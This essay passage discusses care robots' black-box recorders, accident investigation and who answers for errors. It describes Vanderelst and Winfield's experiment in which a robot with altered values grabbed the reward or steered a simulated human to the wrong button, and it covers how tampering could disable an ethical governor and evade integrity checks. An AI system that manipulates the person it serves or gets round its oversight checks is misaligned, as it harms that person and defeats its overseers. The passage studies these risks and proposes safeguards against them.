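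| Rejected options | "Let's calm down now" | A field the maker defines |
| Response | The spoken warning and a raised hand | Optional reply and motor fields |
| Version of the rules | The rule set, a 10 dB margin and a 5-second limit | A field the maker defines |

The last row is easy to forget. If an engineer changes the margin to 15 dB on Tuesday, nobody can use the current settings to explain Monday's remark. The draft has an optional field for the robot's version but no dedicated field for the version of its rules.

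Rejected options are worth recording because a bad response may have been the best one available. Bremner and colleagues' black box stores every option and its scores, along with the robot's beliefs and the rule used to choose between the options. Anyone reading the record can then see whether the robot overlooked a better option or never had one.

A missed breach is harder to investigate than a mistaken remark, because the robot did nothing and there may be no decision to record. The governor's history covers only past interventions. To explain why the robot stayed silent, the black box also has to store the tests in which no rule fired, including which statements were false. The draft suggests saving motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera image perhaps every ten. The woman reaches the water in six seconds, so there could be no camera image of her walk.

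The recorder also has limited space and overwrites its oldest records. They may last long enough to investigate a fall that a neighbour discovers the same day, but a patient may need a month to complain that the robot keeps humiliating her. Longer storage would preserve evidence for her complaint, but also more of her private conversations. One compromise is to delete ordinary sound quickly but protect the half minute around each intervention from overwriting, with access only for an investigation that she has agreed to. This still wouldn't preserve insults that the robot failed to detect, unless she or her husband could press a button to save the recording.

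### Who answers for a mistake?

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through a fictional case. An elderly woman, Rose, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard, falls and lies on the floor until a neighbour finds her. Her care robot should have called for help. The robot's black box shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub linking the sensors in her home, and that its own sensors were producing faulty data. A cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required. The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. She had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, which would have failed anyway because it relied on the same hub.

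The investigators conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed in one of its main safety functions. They recommend adding a backup connection and sending alerts to a maintenance engineer instead of Rose. Neither Rose nor the cleaner designed the alarm system, which depended on a single hub, but either could easily be blamed. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which people take the blame for failures that they didn't fully control.

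They also want investigators to work separately from anyone who assigns blame, as in aviation, so that witnesses speak openly. This is a good rule for learning from accidents, but somebody still has to answer to the person harmed. The draft standard's named contact is useful for that, as long as people treat them as someone to call and not as the person at fault.

Suppose the mediator robot tells the woman to calm down when she is only laughing. If someone lowered the loudness margin last week, that person should explain the change. If the robot set her baseline too low because she mumbled at the start of the session, the designers should answer for how they measured it. If everything worked as specified, the people who wrote and approved the rule are responsible for the fact that it treats every loud voice as anger.

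Suppose a husband insults the wife he cares for and the robot stays silent. The published rules don't monitor a caregiver's language, so the record would show that the robot was working properly. Responsibility would lie with the designers who left out the rule and with any care provider that installed the robot knowing this. The weapons governor's advisor prompts an operator to accept responsibility beforehand, but doing the same here wouldn't make the husband responsible just because he switched the robot on.

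Most such mistakes are too small for a national investigator, but Winfield and colleagues point out that airlines and hospitals routinely investigate minor incidents themselves, often within days or weeks. Winfield and colleagues also count harm to dignity among the possible harms from social robots. A care provider could likewise review mistaken rebukes itself, looking for patterns that a single apology wouldn't fix.

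### The same machinery with different values

The errors described so far have been accidental. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) examined how easily somebody could turn an ethical robot against the person it serves. Two Nao robots played a game with two buttons, one for a reward and one for a penalty. One robot stood in for a human who didn't know which button was which. The other robot knew, and could predict where the "human" was heading.

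At first, the second robot helped by pointing out the right button when the "human" went towards the wrong one, and otherwise it didn't interfere. The researchers then made a trivial change to the program, altering how the robot valued the outcomes but not its predictions or possible actions. With one set of values, it took the reward for itself regardless of what the "human" did. With another, it steered the "human" away from the right button, even though it gained nothing by doing so.

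The "human" in this experiment always followed the robot's pointing, so the results don't show how easily a robot could mislead a real person. They do show that the ability to predict and influence somebody can be used to help or harm them. How much harm tampering could do depends largely on how much the robot knows. Somebody who tampered with the intervening governor could make it nag or stay silent, but they could do much more harm with a robot that has a detailed model of a patient's fears.

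Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires regulation backed by law. In their view, robots are tools, and people are always responsible for how robots behave. Three laboratory demonstrations are not enough to support their stronger claim that, without such laws, ethical robots will increase the risk of malpractice. Whether that is true depends on how often people misuse these robots and how much harm the robots otherwise prevent.

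Model checking offers little protection against tampering. A proof covers only the version that engineers checked, and a dishonest designer could also prove that an aggressive robot follows its aggressive values perfectly. A separate ethical layer may make tampering easier, because attackers, like engineers, can replace its rules without changing the rest of the robot.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider one technical safeguard, a robot that must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and stops working if the check fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker. A designer who wants a harmful robot can leave the check out. The server would also have to check thresholds, since raising the loudness margin to 60 dB disables the yelling rule without changing its wording.

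Shutting down is also a poor response for a care robot, because the woman might be walking towards the wet floor when the check fails. Returning to the last approved version and alerting someone would be better. The draft standard protects the black box's records with a non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental damage, but somebody who alters a record can calculate a new checksum. A cryptographic signature, with a copy of the change history held outside the care provider, would make tampering much easier to detect.

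Outside control addresses a different risk, that the people authorized to change the rules may choose bad ones. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* calls for ethical machines to be transparent to certifiers and accident investigators. An outside body could approve each version of a care robot's rules and check that the robot is running the approved version. This would restrain a provider that wanted the robot to push patients harder to take their medication, but only if the body were independent and could refuse approval.

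Requiring approval for changes shouldn't take away the patient's control. If the woman no longer wants reminders, she shouldn't have to wait for a committee to agree. Engineers could let her immediately reduce what the robot says to her, but require outside approval for any change that removes a safety warning, adds a new kind of intervention or sends information about her to somebody else.
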